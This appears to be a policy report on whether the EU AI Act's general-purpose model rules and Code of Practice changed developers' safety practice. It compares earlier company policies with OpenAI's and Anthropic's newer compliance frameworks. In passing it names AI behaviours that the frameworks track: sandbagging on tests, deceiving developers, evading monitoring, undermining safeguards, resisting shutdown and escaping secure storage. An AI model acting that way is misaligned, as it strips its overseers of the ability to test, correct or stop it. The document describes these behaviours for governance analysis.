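# Early evidence on whether the EU's general-purpose AI rules changed developers' safety practice

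## What do the EU rules require, and which developers signed the code?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its provisions concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that screens job applicants. One chapter concerns the general-purpose models that many of those products are built on, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers of these models have had legal duties since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how a developer can meet the duties. Most large Western developers signed it, but Meta and the main Chinese developers did not.

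Developers have since published many safety policies, test reports and compliance statements, which are the main public evidence on whether the rules changed how they work. This evidence is easy to misread without knowing what the law requires and how much discretion the code gives developers.

### Which models the rules cover

*Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the law, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, however its developer brings it to market. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly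 that much computation. The rule allows exceptions both for models that meet these criteria and for models that don't. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute.

Heavier duties apply to a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the official text as it stood on 27 July 2026, puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. In practice, most classifications depend on training compute. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose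 model.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses that threshold, or after learning that it will. The developer may argue in the notification that the model lacks the capabilities in question. If the Commission rejects the argument, the heavier duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

Compute is only a proxy for danger, but a developer can calculate it before training ends, when nobody can yet test the finished model. Better algorithms need fewer operations to produce the same ability, so Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when it no longer reflects the state of the art. The 2026 amendments left the threshold at 10^25 operations.

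### What Articles 53 and 55 demand

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four main duties for every developer of a general-purpose model: to keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, to give usable information to companies that build on the model, to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and to publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which let anyone download many of their models, therefore get no exemption for a model that crosses the systemic-risk threshold.

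Article 55 is the part that bears on safety practice. Developers of models with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
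- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These requirements don't specify how much testing is enough or what counts as adequate. The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) gives more detail. Independent experts drafted its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

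Signing gives a developer a recognised way to demonstrate compliance but does not give it immunity. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Following a European harmonised standard, once one exists, will give a developer a formal presumption of conformity.

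### The safety chapter in the order a developer applies it

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which states how it assesses and limits systemic risks. The framework must define risk tiers, which are levels of capability or risk that trigger a decision, and describe the safeguards for each tier. It must specify the points during development at which staff will run quick, lighter tests. It must also include a forecast of when the developer expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The developer must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. At least once a year after release, it must check whether the framework still suits its models and whether its staff have followed it.

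Next the developer identifies the risks. It compiles its own list under five broad headings (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole), and here it has some discretion. It has none over the four specified systemic risks, which every signatory must assess:

- **chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm**, for instance where a model makes it much easier for a malicious person to obtain such a weapon;
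- **loss of control**, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- **cyber offence**, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks;
- **harmful manipulation**, the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers.

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could occur and tests the model against them. The tests must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice, meaning the methods that developers of such models accept as the best at a given time. The standard therefore changes as the industry's methods improve, and a test suite that passed in 2025 may fall short a year later. Testers must try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a relevant attacker would, and must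 guard against the model underperforming on purpose. Samwald and colleagues suggest that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The developer then estimates the probability and severity of harm, and may use a verbal score such as "moderate".

In addition to internal testing, signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model for each systemic risk. These evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A developer can go without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if it fails to find qualified evaluators "despite using early search efforts", such as a public call open for 20 business days. In either case, it must justify to the AI Office why it didn't use external evaluators. A developer that relies on a failed search must also allow for the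 extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A developer can use the "similarly safe or safer" excuse only if the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, gives rise to no materially different risk scenario, and has no known feature that would materially increase the risk. A company's new flagship will seldom qualify, because its selling point is usually that it outscores the old one, but a smaller, cheaper version might. The conditions for the reference model are looser. It can be any model that was already on the market when the Code appeared, even one that never went through the Code's own assessment, provided the developer knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

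The developer then uses the results to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Its risk tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above any the model has reached. The decision must include a safety margin in case tests are weak, the model's capabilities later improve or safeguards fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model. The chapter does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk. Each company sets and justifies its own limit, so two signatories could release models with quite different levels of risk, each permitted by its own framework.

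The code requires both safety and security mitigations. Safety mitigations limit what users can do with the model, and they must withstand attempts to defeat them. Developers can choose among methods such as filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages. The requirements are stricter for security mitigations, which protect the model from theft. The developer must specify which attackers it defends against, including at least insiders and a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. An appendix lists security measures, such as keeping an internal registry of every device that stores the model's parameters, but a developer may substitute others that achieve the same objective. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one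 that anyone can already download.

Before release, the developer compiles a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must include all test results relevant to the risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office must receive the report by the day of release, but it may allow up to 15 more business days if it considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory immediately sends a shorter interim report. The chapter does not require developers to wait for the AI Office's approval before release. Developers must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace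 it within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

The public sees much less of this. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A public summary with little detail is therefore weak evidence that the assessment itself lacked detail.

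After release, the developer must monitor how people use the model. It must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access for further research, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible disclosure. The developer must also name people to take responsibility for risk management, oversee it and check it, and give them the staff and computing resources to do so.

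The reporting period for a serious incident begins when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must report the incident if it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model or a model's own escape from secure storage | 5 days |
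| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

### The dates, and what the 2026 amendments moved

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect on 2 August. The chapter on general-purpose models applied from that day, but the article on fines did not, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can demand information and access to models, order developers to reduce risk or withdraw a model, and fine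 them up to 3% of global annual turnover. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but leaves the 2025, 2026 and 2027 dates for general-purpose models unchanged. The amendments also extend the AI Office's supervision to most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model.

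### Who signed and who did not

In September 2026, the European Commission's online *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other 15 were AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It has therefore made the same safety commitments as OpenAI or Google, but must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

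Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are also missing from the list of signatories, but the list doesn't show whether they refused or never engaged.

In April 2026 the European Commission still listed 28 full signatories to the code. Eight small organisations have since left the list and one has joined, while every large developer on it has stayed. Signatories may withdraw at any time. The number of signatories is weak evidence about safety, because the Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

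### What non-signatories owe, and the good-faith allowance

Developers that do not sign the Code still have to meet all their legal duties. The European Commission expects them to report the measures they have taken and explain how these satisfy the law, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. Non-signatories may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office initially knows less about what they do. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code.

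The Commission also gave signatories time, acknowledging that some measures, especially cybersecurity, would take a while to put in place because the code was published so late. In its guidance on signing, it said the AI Office would "not necessarily" treat incomplete implementation as a broken commitment. In its guidance on the scope of the duties, it said without that qualification that the AI Office would not do so. Under both documents, the AI Office would presume good faith and work with the company towards full adherence. The allowance covered the first year, and the Commission has undertaken to enforce every obligation in full from 2 August 2026. A gap in a signatory's documents from before that date may therefore reflect unfinished work that the AI Office tolerated, while the same gap in a later document is harder to excuse.

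California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026, and several developers address both it and the EU rules in a single document. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Their developers must publish a report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

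## What were developers already doing before August 2025?

Several large developers had been publishing safety policies since 2023, and much of the Code resembles those policies. If a company already ran a test in July 2025 and still runs it in 2026, its practice has not changed, even though the law now requires the test. Judging the effect of the rules therefore requires comparing what developers do now with what they did before August 2025.

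### Safety policies, the Seoul commitments and system cards

Anthropic published the first voluntary safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It developed the policy with METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework.

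Under both policies, the company describes a dangerous capability, tests whether its model has it, and promises stronger safeguards or a halt if it does. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic compared what such people could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023, given funding and up to a year. OpenAI graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical. It would release a model only if the grade after safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing one only if the grade was high or lower.

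In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The text, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Companies also promised to define thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below them. The wording left companies a lot of discretion, since they would consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" and their approaches "may evolve in the future" as long as they explained the changes publicly. The text sets no penalty for breaking a promise.

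Four more companies joined later, making twenty. By March 2025, twelve of them had published a safety policy: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. IBM and Samsung had published related documents. METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists the other six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), as having no published framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the twenty. Meta later refused to sign the Code, but it already had a stated safety process.

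Developers were also issuing system cards, public documents that describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, written for the Paris summit, listed cards for six products, from the image generator DALL·E 3 to Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. But in July 2025 Henry Papadatos, who had given feedback on drafts of the Code, wrote in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* that companies issued such cards inconsistently and that many cards contained no safety evaluations. CSET cited a report that found fewer than half of the companies reviewed had described substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harms such as bioterrorism.

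### The Oxford mapping study

The most direct comparison between company documents and the Code comes from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined the safety and security section of the third draft, released in March 2025. For each measure, they searched public documents, including safety policies and system cards, from more than a dozen companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and copied out the relevant passages. For most measures under the draft's sixteen safety commitments, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

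Stelling and colleagues set out only to show where industry precedent existed. They caution that their report does not indicate legal compliance, and they take no position on what the Code or the companies' policies should contain. A passage can cover the same subject as a measure but promise much less, and a promise in a policy doesn't show that staff kept it. The method can also miss any safeguards that companies haven't described publicly.

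Five companies out of more than a dozen is less than half, and the five may differ from measure to measure, so it is possible that no company met every measure. The study also mapped a draft of the Code, and the final version, published a day before the study, differs in places. For example, *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) points out that earlier drafts contained whistleblower provisions, whereas the final text only refers to an existing EU directive.

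### Which practices were common and which were rare

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) counts how many of the twelve published policies include each of nine elements. METR had found these elements the year before in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The right-hand column below gives the nearest requirement in the final Code.

| Element | Policies with it, of 12 | Nearest requirement in the Code |
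|---|---|---|
| Process for updating the policy | 12 | Regular review of the framework |
| Protection of model weights from theft | 11 | Security mitigations |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 11 | Safety mitigations |
| Internal or external oversight | 10 | Named people responsible for risk |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Risk tiers |
| Set times for evaluations | 9 | Tests at set points and before release |
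| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | No release while risk is unacceptable |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | No further development while risk is unacceptable |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Testing as hard as a relevant attacker would |

METR counted stated intentions as well as firm commitments, so its counts are generous, but they still varied widely between companies. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and G42 contained all nine elements. The first three were bound to, because METR had built the list from their policies. xAI's draft contained five elements, and Cohere's and Nvidia's policies contained three each. Mistral, which signed the Code, had no policy for METR to assess.

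The policies also covered the four specified systemic risks unevenly. Eleven of the twelve dealt with biological or chemical weapons in some form, and at least nine dealt with cyberattacks. Anthropic, the first company to publish a policy, was an exception on cyberattacks. Loss of control is harder to count because companies divided it up differently. xAI and Naver named it, Google DeepMind tracked the risk of models deceiving their developers, and Meta and G42 listed nothing comparable. Only OpenAI and Nvidia listed persuasion or manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, so by August no policy from a signatory of the safety chapter included it as a tracked risk.

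### Two measures compared with company documents

Risk tiers seem to have stronger precedent in earlier company policies than many other parts of the Code, but neither Microsoft's policy nor xAI's draft clearly satisfies the Code's rule on them, Measure 4.1. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) prints that rule alongside extracts from company policies. Microsoft already sorted models into low, medium, high and critical risk. But it described its thresholds as qualitative and valued their flexibility, and a regulator could reasonably doubt that a threshold such as "meaningful uplift" to an expert is measurable, as the Code requires. xAI's draft of February 2025 had numerical benchmarks, but presented them as metrics that "could be used", which did not commit the company to using them.

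Outside testing is one area where developers did more than they had committed to. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had helped with its risk assessments, and that the American and British government institutes had evaluated two of its models, o1-preview and o1. This is a precedent for the Code's rule on independent evaluators, but the Code makes such testing the default for every systemic risk. In 2024, OpenAI could have released o1 without any outside testing and broken no rule of this kind.

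### Did the Code only write down what companies already did?

In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that industry best practice and the "expertise and experience of providers" continued to inform their work. The Commission also invited model developers to dedicated workshops with the chairs, which fed into each round of drafting. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve companies' existing policies, describes them as a source and point of reference for legislation more widely.

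Prović, a policy officer at the AI Office, concludes that the required framework mirrors the policies OpenAI and Anthropic had already written, with more detail added, and that the Code mainly gives legal weight to norms that governments and companies had already accepted. Some critics suspect that companies shaped the text to suit themselves. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules for advanced AI (Euronews, 2025). Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, objected that a few American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the Code.

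Access doesn't prove that the companies got what they wanted. According to IAPP, an organisation for privacy professionals, a technology trade association conceded that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures but still called the final Code overly prescriptive. CSET took nearly the opposite view to Prović, judging that the safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices", partly because companies had almost never defined how much risk they would accept.

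That last point is consistent with METR's finding of capability thresholds in nine policies, because a capability threshold describes only what a model can do, such as help a novice make a known pathogen. Companies had mostly defined these capabilities without specifying how likely anyone was to use the model that way, how many people would be harmed, or how much expected harm the company would tolerate.

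The two views also conflict less than they seem to, because they compare the Code with different things. Prović compares it with the principles that leading companies and governments had endorsed, while CSET compares it with what companies in general did. The Code combines practices that had been scattered across many companies and expects each signatory with a systemic-risk model to follow all of them. Full adherence might therefore require few changes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, mostly to fill gaps such as manipulation, but many from Mistral or xAI. Little change in the leaders' documents after August 2025 would be weak evidence that the rules had failed. A new safety process at a company that had none before would be more informative about the rules' effect, though the company might have built one anyway as its models improved.

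The Code changes a company's legal position even where it copies existing practice exactly. A company could easily drop a voluntary promise. OpenAI, for example, told governments in February 2025 that it evaluated the risk of persuasion, then removed the category from its framework two months later. A signatory to the Code can still revise its framework, but the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires it to keep the framework at least state-of-the-art and record how and why it made each change. Seoul signatories had also promised to explain their changes, but no regulator had the power to reject their explanations. Under the Code, a regulator can do so and, since August 2026, can also fine the company. Nemitz and Oueslati expect a further effect in American courts, where a judge might treat failure to follow the Code as negligence, though they cite no case in which this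 has happened.

This legal change is real, but its effect on conduct is hard to observe. It would show mainly in companies keeping promises they would otherwise have dropped. A company that keeps running its old tests because of the law looks the same as one that never meant to stop.

The baseline is not entirely free of EU influence. The AI Act had been in force since August 2024, and the first drafts of the Code came out while companies were preparing policies for the Paris deadline. Some companies may have written those policies with the EU rules in mind. A comparison that starts in August 2025 would miss any such early effect.

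### Where an effect should show first

The most useful places to look are the measures that few companies followed beforehand. The following list draws on METR's counts, on Papadatos's account of where the Code exceeded existing practice, and on the text of the Seoul commitments:

- Assessing harmful manipulation. Policies and system cards would show this publicly.
- Covering all four specified risks. Papadatos found no company framework that did so comprehensively in July 2025.
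- Modelling the routes by which a risk could lead to harm, which companies often skipped.
- Estimating the probability and severity of harm. Companies typically compared test results with capability thresholds and went no further. Outsiders may see only a summary of the new estimates.
- Using independent evaluators for each systemic risk. A system card can name them.
- Forecasting when a model will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far. None of METR's nine common elements corresponds to this.
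- Reporting serious incidents to a regulator by a fixed deadline. The Seoul commitments contain no such duty, and the AI Office would receive these reports without necessarily publishing them.

Drawing out a model's full capabilities and setting conditions for a halt belong in a middle group. The leading companies already had policies on both, so changes in these practices would be visible mainly at companies such as xAI and Cohere.

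## How have developers' safety frameworks changed since then?

Anthropic and OpenAI each used to publish one safety document, a voluntary safety policy. Each now also publishes a compliance framework meant to satisfy legal requirements. Google DeepMind still publishes a single document but has changed its contents.

These public documents were slow to change. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared the Code with the frameworks that major developers were using in November 2025, three months after the duties took effect. OpenAI's framework still dated from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May, while Google DeepMind had issued a new version in September. Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect in California. OpenAI published its own on 28 May 2026, about nine weeks before the Commission could enforce the EU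 rules. The dates are consistent with pressure from either law. They are weak evidence of when the work began, because a signatory may have given the AI Office a confidential framework months before it published anything.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that the EU's Code requires. The AI Office should therefore hold a fuller version. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its voluntary Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. Much of the new text therefore has a counterpart in the older policy.

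The two documents differ most plainly on how severe a harm must be to count. In the Frontier Governance Framework, systemic risks include foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a far higher threshold of death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI chose that threshold to concentrate on the worst outcomes.

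The lower figures come from California's SB 53, which sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Code has no equivalent threshold. OpenAI's definition of loss of control combines the Code's language about being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model with SB 53's language about conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

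This severity line determines which harms OpenAI must consider. OpenAI sets no numerical limit on how likely such a harm may be before it holds a model back, and commits only to keeping the risk within "acceptable levels".

### The three tiers

OpenAI sorts model capabilities into three tiers for each of three risks. It has not worked out tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach to that risk exploratory.

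| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Help equivalent to public resources, or material help with attacks that use known methods | Removes bottlenecks to larger operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
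| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Minimal advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Meaningful help that lets novices make a known biological or chemical threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human help |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of test | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control |

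For cyber offence and CBRN, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat almost word for word the thresholds that the Preparedness Framework calls High and Critical. Tier 1 is a label for capabilities below those thresholds. OpenAI had removed its "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025 because it did not use them in its work, so the return of a bottom tier probably changes little in practice.

OpenAI wrote the old thresholds to catch models that could contribute to thousands of deaths, but it now applies them under a definition that starts at 50 deaths. If a model gave trained chemists minor help with an attack that killed 100 people, the harm would exceed the new severity line, but the model could still be in Tier 1, which includes minor help to experts. OpenAI could still judge the risk unacceptable because it considers all the available evidence, but it would not do so based on the tier alone.

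The tiers for loss of control are a bigger change. In this area, the Preparedness Framework has thresholds only for AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The framework lists sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), undermining safeguards and resisting shutdown as topics for further research, without thresholds. The Frontier Governance Framework includes deception and evasion of monitoring in its loss-of-control tiers, though OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

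OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, is much more specific than its Frontier Governance Framework about what happens when a model reaches a threshold. A model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The Frontier Governance Framework attaches no such consequence to Tier 3. There, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, and says it may approve further development once the risk is acceptable.

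OpenAI also seems to use the voluntary policy for urgent decisions. Five days after the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based that conclusion on the Preparedness Framework, although Tier 3 of the compliance framework describes the same capability.

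### What OpenAI added, and where it wrote "may"

The clearest additions concern who is responsible for safety and how it is checked. OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU, is responsible for following the Code, and its board of directors oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions, and a committee of the main board oversees them. The Irish board's role is new, and EU law is the only explanation for it. The board's power is less clear, because OpenAI does not explicitly give the directors a right to stop a release and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for further detail on who approves deployments.

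OpenAI also promises to assess the framework at least once every 12 months. If it finds that it has not followed the Code, it will write and carry out a remediation plan. Its earlier procedure relied on employees raising concerns, which the company would then investigate. A scheduled check can find a lapse that nobody has reported, so this is a real change to the written policy. OpenAI promises the remediation plan only for the Code, not for SB 53, which makes it one of the few commitments with a specifically European source. OpenAI does not promise to use an outside assessor or publish the findings.

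OpenAI also added a promise to decide every six months whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models, which are largely confidential documents it gives the AI Office. Some press reports wrongly described this as a promise to publish a safety report every six months. The exceptions are close to the Code's, but OpenAI exempts any model whose capabilities have not "materially" changed, which gives it a little more room. The company separately says that it publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reports at launch, which it already did.

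OpenAI has moved closer to the Code on risk estimation. It says it now estimates the severity and probability of harm for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework already called for an assessment of how likely severe harm was after safeguards, but a regular estimate for each risk would be a substantial step. The framework doesn't include any of OpenAI's estimates, so outsiders can't tell whether they are numbers or verbal scores.

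OpenAI's compliance document is weaker on the use of outside experts than both the Code and the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework. In the compliance document, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, including independent evaluators. The Code makes independent testing the default. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says that it *will* work with third parties to evaluate a model if it decides that the model needs deeper testing and if such testing is available and feasible. The compliance document also says only that OpenAI "may" run lighter tests between full assessments, although the Code requires a framework to specify when staff will run them.

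The weak wording does not release OpenAI from the Code, and the confidential framework may be stricter than its summary. Lawyers have a reason to write "may" in a public document, because a regulator could later compare the document with the company's conduct. The wording is therefore poor evidence of how much outside testing OpenAI does.

Some of the text mainly restates existing work under the Code's headings. OpenAI groups its security measures under protection of unreleased model weights, interface access, insider threats and security assurance, the same subjects in the same order as the Code's security appendix. The measures include encryption, approval by more than one person, staff screening and simulated attacks. OpenAI does not say in the framework which of these, if any, it introduced because of the Code.

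### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic split its documents five months before OpenAI did. In December 2025 it announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, which explains how the company assesses and limits cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. The framework sorts model capabilities into tiers and covers safeguards, protection of model weights and incident response. Anthropic's July 2026 description of the framework also lists harmful manipulation as a risk.

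Anthropic said California's SB 53 prompted the framework, which would also serve "other regulatory requirements". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance frameworks as aimed at both SB 53 and the EU rules. Anthropic said much of its framework grew out of practices it had followed for years. It valued SB 53 because developers could no longer quietly abandon such commitments when models became more capable or competition increased.

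Two months later, Anthropic openly abandoned several of its voluntary commitments in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Earlier versions, the first issued in 2023, had presented the policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves several of the most demanding measures into the recommendations for the industry.

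Anthropic mainly argues that one company cannot keep the overall risk low. If it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also reports the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting this would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

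Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. It will hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if all competitors with such models have strong protections that it has not yet matched. Anthropic currently sets a high bar for "highly capable", defining it as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

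Anthropic's security commitments changed in a similar way. The company keeps its current protections, which it calls ASL-3, including automated filters on model inputs and outputs and controls against model theft. It no longer promises unilaterally to reach RAND Security Level 4, a standard that would protect model weights against attackers working for a state. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic has not lowered any existing safeguard, so the loosening concerns future models.

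Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped a threshold that models were getting close to and kept only the higher one, about compressing two years of progress into one. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. Anthropic's growing difficulty in measuring its models is at least as plausible a reason for dropping the threshold as any new law.

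The rewrite also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that pose significant further risk. In each report, Anthropic must assess the overall level of risk and explain why the benefits justify it, whereas a system card accompanies a particular release. Anthropic must now also maintain a public Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for security, safeguards and other work, but it does not treat these goals as binding.

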